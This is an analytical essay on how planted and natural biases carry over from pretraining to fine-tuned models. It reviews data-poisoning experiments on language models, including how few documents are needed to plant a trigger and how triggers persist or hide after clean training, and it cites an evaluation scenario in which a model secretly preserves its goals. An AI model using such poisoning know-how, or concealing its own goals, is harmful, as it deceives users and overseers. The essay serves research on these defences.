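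Every model in this experiment saw 100 billion tokens, so the share and the number of planted tokens always rose together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination.

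The share of text taken up by 250 documents, with the two middle values calculated from the others, was as follows.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The trigger worked about equally well in all four models, although the planted documents' share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. With 100 documents, the trigger worked in none of the models. At least in this range, its success therefore depended on the number of documents rather than their share.

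Larger models might learn faster from rare examples, which could cancel out the dilution by other text. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. At a fixed model size, the number of planted documents still determined the result across this fourfold range.

The two papers agree fairly well on the amount of planted text required. A planted document in the later experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 documents contain 168,000 tokens and 250 contain 420,000. The threshold lies between these two amounts, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues found, above 100,000 tokens and at most a million. The match is rough because the two experiments planted different documents, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before.

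Souly and colleagues also planted a behaviour in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They did this by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But when they packed many planted examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suspect that it needs a certain number of separate weight updates on planted text.

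I don't expect the number of planted texts alone to decide the outcome for a preference without a trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains a made-up trigger, so adding more of it cannot contradict the planted link, whereas ordinary text about printers can contradict a planted brand preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 planted comparisons favour brand A, and that a corpus already contains 1,000 other comparisons, half of which favour A. The planted text raises A's share from 50% to 75%. In a corpus ten times as large, with 10,000 ordinary comparisons split the same way, the same planted text raises it only to about 55%.

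As the corpus grows, the trigger stays reliable, in the sense used for the images, while the brand preference becomes less so. Neither paper tested this difference, since Zhang and colleagues planted their preferences at only one level. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a fixed number of documents could produce a widespread accidental bias.

### Further training on clean text

Once a model has learned a trigger, further training on text without it weakens the effect slowly. Souly and colleagues waited until the German trigger worked almost every time, then continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Each step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps is about 3.6 billion tokens. The trigger's effect weakened but did not disappear.

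In one run from a late checkpoint, the decline was roughly logarithmic. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps removes about as much of the effect as going from 10 to 100. A researcher who extrapolated from the first few steps would expect the trigger to stop working much sooner than it would.

The rate of decline also depended on how the planted examples were spread through the training data, even though the trigger worked almost perfectly in every model when clean training began. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. Evidently, two models can respond equally to a trigger but differ in how firmly they have learned it. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases, so they drew no general rule.

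Clean training also makes the trigger harder to find. Right after planting, some models switched to German even for strings that only resembled the trigger. This stopped quickly with further training on clean text, while the response to the exact trigger faded slowly. Tests that use approximate versions of a planted feature may therefore miss it in a model that has since had a lot of clean training.

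Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues treated German replies as a stand-in for unwanted behaviour and wrote a small dataset to discourage them, pairing German questions with English answers. None of the examples contained the trigger. After training on 2,000 of them, Pythia almost never switched to German when the trigger appeared, whether or not it had received general instruction training first.

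They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, after planting the trigger in it during fine-tuning. At least 100 German questions with English answers reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

The models may have kept the link between the trigger and German despite the low success rates. The new data may have taught them to avoid German in general, which would hide the link without removing it. Pythia's instruction training used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the training against German replies used it too, the original link must still be present in the fixed weights, and removing the added weights would restore it. One could test for a hidden link by fine-tuning the corrected model on ordinary German conversations and then trying the trigger again.

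### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues planted documents about AI systems in pretraining text to produce a general tendency that, like the preference for a printer, needs no trigger. They tested for it with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an acceptable and an unacceptable action. In one question, a model designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. They had written planted documents for 2,671 of the questions and none for the rest.

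The table gives the share of unacceptable choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect. They reduced how often the model chose the unacceptable action from 45% to 9%, which is probably not due to chance, and the effect extended to questions that no document had covered. The evidence for the opposite effect, a rise from 45% to 51%, is weak. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and there was no difference on the other questions. With only one pretraining run for each condition, the rise could also be due to chance.

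The benefit persisted after the models went through the same post-training. When the prompt also asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour made unacceptable choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model.

After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour ended up better than the unaltered model, though worse than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Measuring the bias before post-training would have ranked the bad-behaviour model and the unaltered model in the wrong order.

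The timing of the planted text mattered too. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of documents about good behaviour to the last 1% of training, or 5.5 billion throughout. After post-training, the models made unacceptable choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively, so about a tenth of the text worked nearly as well when it came last. They also found that documents about bad behaviour could cause a lasting increase in unacceptable choices when they came late in training.

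This complicates any rule based only on the number of documents. It also means that continued pretraining, which Feng and colleagues used, may overstate the effect the same text would have if it were spread through the whole corpus.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swaps instruction data between existing models, OLMo and T5, without planting any text. It trains each combination of model and instruction data with three random seeds, then measures 32 cognitive biases in each trained model. To test for anchoring, for example, it asks the model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first mentioning the figure of 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score between −1 and 1.

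The silhouette score measures whether models in the same group have more similar sets of 32 scores than models in different groups. It is 1 if the groups are perfectly separate and about 0 if they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014.

Pretraining clearly matters more in this comparison, but 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlap a good deal. The two models differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text. The paper acknowledges that pretraining models from scratch would have made the claim stronger.

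LoRA may have made the models more likely to group by pretraining, since it leaves the pretrained weights in place and so limits how much the instruction data can change the model. The paper therefore repeats the comparison with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two instruction datasets. These models also grouped by pretraining, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

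### Why some planted behaviours persist

The experiments differ in how closely the second round of training relates to the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues post-trained their models on sensible answers to ordinary questions. A model that produces gibberish only after a trigger already answers such questions sensibly, so nothing in the data directly trains it to stop producing gibberish after the trigger.

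The same reasoning applies to the planted preference for a printer brand. Few post-training conversations are likely to compare two printer brands, so a model can become a polite assistant and keep that preference. By contrast, a model that answers German questions in German makes an error on every example that requires an English answer. Training then makes German less likely in general, including after a trigger that never appears in the post-training data.

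So post-training data can weaken a trigger's effect without including the trigger, if they overlap with the planted response. Zhang and colleagues' other results fit this, since a planted safety-related behaviour did not measurably persist through post-training that included safety data. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their model with good examples became slightly worse during post-training. They point out that the safety data dealt mostly with misuse by people and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

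Some planted behaviours are easier for a model to learn than others. Producing gibberish is easy, because almost any string of random characters will do, and a few hundred documents are enough to teach it. A false fact is harder, because true statements in the rest of the corpus contradict it. If a complicated behaviour is missing after post-training, the model may have lost it or may never have learned it properly. Zhang and colleagues could not easily tell which had happened, because most of their planted behaviours are conversational and difficult to measure before a model has learned to converse.

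Model size had no consistent effect in these experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger models more readily learned to repeat the text of a prompt after a trigger, but the other planted behaviours showed no clear pattern. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per weight and the largest about 14. The larger models were therefore less thoroughly trained, which could hide a real effect of size or create an apparent one.

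Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size, and found that size made little difference to how many planted documents a model needs to learn a trigger. But they did not put those models through post-training, so the result doesn't show whether the models would keep the trigger. They mention earlier evidence that planted behaviours persist better in larger models, but it comes from experiments that planted the behaviour after pretraining. Testing whether this also holds for text planted in pretraining data would require putting planted and control models of several sizes, each trained on text in proportion to its size, through the same realistic post-training.

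## Tests on pretrained models whose biases were not planted

Downloaded models have biases that nobody planted. It is harder to prove that these transfer, because researchers usually have no otherwise identical model without the suspected bias and must compare the adapted model with something less closely matched.

### Fences, tennis balls and hats

Salman and colleagues looked for biases in a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. They wanted features that predict a single class and are easy to draw over any picture, so they chose a chain-link pattern for "chainlink fence", a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a hat for "cowboy hat". To check that the network relied on each feature, they drew it over the ImageNet pictures, and each time the predictions shifted towards the expected class.

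The yellow circle is the clearest bias of the three. A picture with a chain-link pattern across it shows something like a fence, and ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so "chainlink fence" is a defensible answer. In a new task with no fence class, though, responding to the pattern this way can only cause errors.

Salman and colleagues then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has none of the three classes, and drew the features over its test images. They compared the adapted networks with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. An accurate network should predict each of the ten classes about 10% of the time. The networks trained from scratch stayed close to that, while the adapted ones predicted some classes far more often than others, under both frozen-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The fence pattern had the same effect on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes,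 and the yellow circle had it on CIFAR-100 and on datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes. They report results for the hat only on CIFAR-10. They show all these results in charts and don't give numbers for the size of the skew.

Plotting the predicted classes shows which classes the errors fall into, but it can miss errors that are spread evenly. A network that guessed at random whenever it saw a fence pattern would also predict each class 10% of the time, so an even distribution doesn't prove that the networks trained from scratch still recognised the objects. Comparing their accuracy with and without the pattern would show whether they did.

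A skewed distribution also doesn't prove that the fence class is responsible. The pattern changes every picture in a similar way, so it may move all the representations in a similar direction, and a new last layer would then favour the classes that lie in that direction. Another conspicuous pattern, such as a grey spiral that belongs to no ImageNet class, might skew the predictions just as much. Salman and colleagues don't report testing such a pattern.

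### The missing control

The comparison with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 shows that pretraining on ImageNet made the pretrained networks respond to the pattern, but it doesn't show which photographs or labels were the cause. A network trained from scratch lacks everything a network learns from ImageNet, not only the link between a pattern and a class. ImageNet also has photographs of cages, nets and woven baskets, so pretraining on it may make any network sensitive to crossed lines, even without a class for fences.

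*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* made the same kind of comparison but found slightly less position bias in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch. Pretraining also improved accuracy most on the datasets with the strongest position bias. The difference between two such models therefore reflects both the bias that pretraining added and the bias it prevented. This should matter less for the chain-link test, because CIFAR-10 presumably contains few fences.

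A matched control would be a second ImageNet network, trained in the same way but without the fence photographs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, built such controls for other classes. They trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the ImageNet classes, and adapted them to new tasks. For an upstream class C and a downstream image t, they estimated

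influence of C on t = E[score | C included] − E[score | C left out],

where the score is the probability that the adapted network gives to the correct label of t. A negative influence means that the class makes the network worse at recognising that image.

Jain and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10 often labelled a horse. The ImageNet class "sorrel horse" had a strong negative influence on the network's prediction for this picture. When they pretrained new networks without that class, the adapted networks labelled the dog correctly more often over 20 runs. This is about as close as anyone has come to tracing an unplanted error to its source in the pretraining data with a matched control.

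The evidence across many images is weaker. Jain and colleagues removed 14 classes one at a time, with 20 runs each, and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. They then looked at 26 pairs of a class and an image on which that class had a strong negative influence. Removing the class made correct predictions more frequent for 16 pairs (61.5%) and less frequent for nine (34.6%). If removal made no difference and the pairs were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. In a larger set of 112 images, predictions improved for 53% and got worse for 34%.

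Predictions on some images may have got worse because removing a class also removes useful photographs, as Jain and colleagues point out. An experimenter could allow for this by removing an unrelated class from the comparison network's training data, so that both networks learn from 999 classes.

The 14 classes did not include fences, tennis balls or cowboy hats. Salman and colleagues report about an hour per pretraining run for a small network, so the missing test, with five networks pretrained with the fence class and five without it, would take about ten hours on one graphics processor. Fences would still appear behind zoo animals and around tennis courts, so a third group of networks should train without the fence class or those pictures. If the skew disappeared in the second group, the label "chainlink fence" would be the cause. If it disappeared only in the third, fences in the pictures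 would be enough to cause it without the label.

The same approach is far more expensive for large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* rejects pretraining one model on several corpora as "costly and unrealistic", so it swaps instruction data instead.

### Social bias in CLIP

Ramos and colleagues looked for transfer by comparing existing models. They measured social bias in 29 versions of CLIP and built downstream systems from ten that had similar general accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. In each system, they froze CLIP and a language model and trained only a small two-layer network that passes CLIP's representations to the language model. They trained all ten networks with the same data and settings, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images.

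They measured two kinds of bias at each stage. The first is unequal performance between groups. For CLIP, they compared how often the correct caption ranked in the top five for pictures of each group. For the finished systems, they compared the accuracy of answers and the quality of captions for each group.

The other kind is a misleading association. For a description such as "a smart person", they took the 1,000 faces that CLIP matched best and computed

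MaxSkew = max over groups of log(share among the 1,000 / share among all faces).

If women make up half of the faces but 75% of the best matches, the result is log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41. A value of 0 means every group has its expected share. The downstream tests measured whether answers exaggerated associations in the training data, and whether a classifier could guess a person's group more easily from generated captions than from human ones.

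None of the 28 rank correlations between upstream and downstream bias was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. Ramos and colleagues also checked the direction of the gaps, because their measure of unequal performance doesn't show which group does worse. When a CLIP model did better on lighter-skinned people, the finished system did not reliably do the same, and the direction of gender gaps did not reliably carry over either.

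With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten. If the true correlation were 0.5 in all 28 cases, roughly eight tests should have been significant, but none was. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against the correlation being moderate in all 28 cases, but weak evidence against a moderate correlation in any particular case.

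A low correlation is compatible with a causal effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that differences in upstream bias typically change downstream bias by 2 points, while unrelated differences between the models change it by 10. The correlation would be only about 0.2. In a planting experiment, the models differ only in the planted bias and in chance variation between runs, so with enough runs the experiment could detect the 2-point effect.

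Ramos and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to the frozen language model. In their account, every system has to translate its images into representations that this one model can use, so the systems become alike whichever CLIP model they started from. To test this, they gave each model the same set of images and compared which pairs it represents as similar. On a scale where 1 is identical, the average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before downstream training to 0.994 after it.

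They describe this as proof that upstream bias becomes largely irrelevant, which goes too far, because a bias may depend on a few directions in the representation that hardly affect the overall arrangement of images. A more direct test would be to train the small network several times on each CLIP model. If the explanation is right, the bias should vary about as much between training runs with the same CLIP model as it does between different CLIP models.

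The result seems to conflict with the yellow-square experiments, in which freezing the pretrained network preserved more of the bias. But those experiments trained a single linear layer, and a two-layer network trained on more than half a million images can reshape its inputs far more. All ten systems also learned any social biases in their shared training data, which may have hidden smaller differences inherited from CLIP.

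Without any adaptation, upstream and downstream bias are closely related. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a model associated each face with positive or negative words. They then had the same model retrieve the best-matching words for each face and averaged how positive these were. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.83. Both measures come from the same similarities between images and words, which partly explains the high correlation, but Ghate and colleagues argue that the result isn't trivial because the correlation varied between social groups. This study and the one by Ramos and colleagues can both be right, because Ghate and colleagues compared faces or words within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared whole models.

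### Changing an unplanted bias

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They gave existing image-and-text models one more pass of pretraining, gradually replacing words like "woman" in the captions with words like "person". For comparison, they gave the original models an extra pass with unaltered captions. For one model, most of the improvement in ordinary performance came from the extra training rather than the neutral words.

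The neutral captions generally reduced gender bias before fine-tuning but had no consistent effect on the models' tendency to exaggerate gender associations afterwards. On one question-answering dataset, this tendency fell in one model and rose in another. Cabello and colleagues conclude that the biases before and after fine-tuning are independent.

The models' upstream bias may have fallen less than the measure suggests. The test has a model fill in a missing gendered word and always accepts a neutral one, so a model can appear less biased just by predicting "person" more often. If its associations between gender and objects did not change, there was little improvement to pass on. Performance gaps between groups did narrow in most of the models on one question-answering dataset and in image retrieval. However, most of these results come from single runs.

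### How natural biases differ from a planted square

A yellow square is easy to learn because it looks the same in every picture, while people, backgrounds and signs of gender vary much more. If easily learned features leave a clearer trace in the pretrained layers, experiments with squares will overstate how much natural biases transfer. Testing this would require planting features of graded difficulty in otherwise identical upstream data, which none of the transfer studies with labelled upstream data has done. The closest evidence is the salience effect Wang and Russakovsky found, but they varied the downstream task, not the upstream feature.

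Which features are easy also depends on how a model was pretrained. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced which parts of two pictures made a model represent them as similar. CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the pictures, while SimCLR and a similar model, Barlow Twins, matched them by the trucks themselves. Adding the logo to every test picture cut the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier of eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that CLIP learns to read text because doing so helps it match pictures with captions. Finding that a planted square transfers from one kind of pretraining may therefore be little evidence that it would transfer from another.

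Natural biases also overlap with useful features, as gender does with the visible signs of age. Overlap should make a bias harder to remove, because downstream training tends to keep features that help with the task. It could also make a bias easier to remove, because ordinary downstream pictures activate the shared features and training can then change them, whereas pictures without a planted square don't activate the square's separate features. The link between age and gender persists on balanced data, which suggests that the first effect can be stronger. Nobody has varied the amount of overlap while holding everything else fixed. *BiasFlow* reports mixed results for smiles, but these don't settle the question, and the paper warns that they don't establish a cause.

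The third difference is that natural biases usually appear in the downstream data, where they can make transfer stronger or weaker. Researchers have tested this more than the other differences. Wang and Russakovsky found more transfer when gender was a useful cue downstream, and much less bias overall when they weakened the cue. The chest X-ray model in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* still responded to text annotations after full fine-tuning on data that rewarded this response. It also kept the response in 122 of 123 images when the researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers and the classification layer.

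Inheritance is also harder to measure when the cue is common in the downstream data. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on a medical version of CLIP that represented X-rays as similar because of their text annotations. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but in the more varied of its two data sources, it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of X-rays from patients without the disease. The classifier could have learned to rely on text from its own training images, which came from sources with different annotations. The pretrained model probably made that easier, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the error it caused.

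Finally, a real model has many biases at once, but planting experiments usually study one. When several cues predict the same answer, the network might rely less on each one. It could also keep using the remaining cues when one is removed, such as leads and lawns when people are removed from the dog pictures. Wang and Russakovsky note that the biases in a real task may conflict, but they leave this for future work. Bordt and Pawelczyk found negligible interactions between ten planted experiments in one language model, but those experiments were not designed to influence the same prediction. A direct test would need four versions of the upstream data, with a yellow square on some of the dogs, a blue circle on some, both on the same dogs, or neither. Pretraining a ResNet-18 on all four would take about four hours per repetition.
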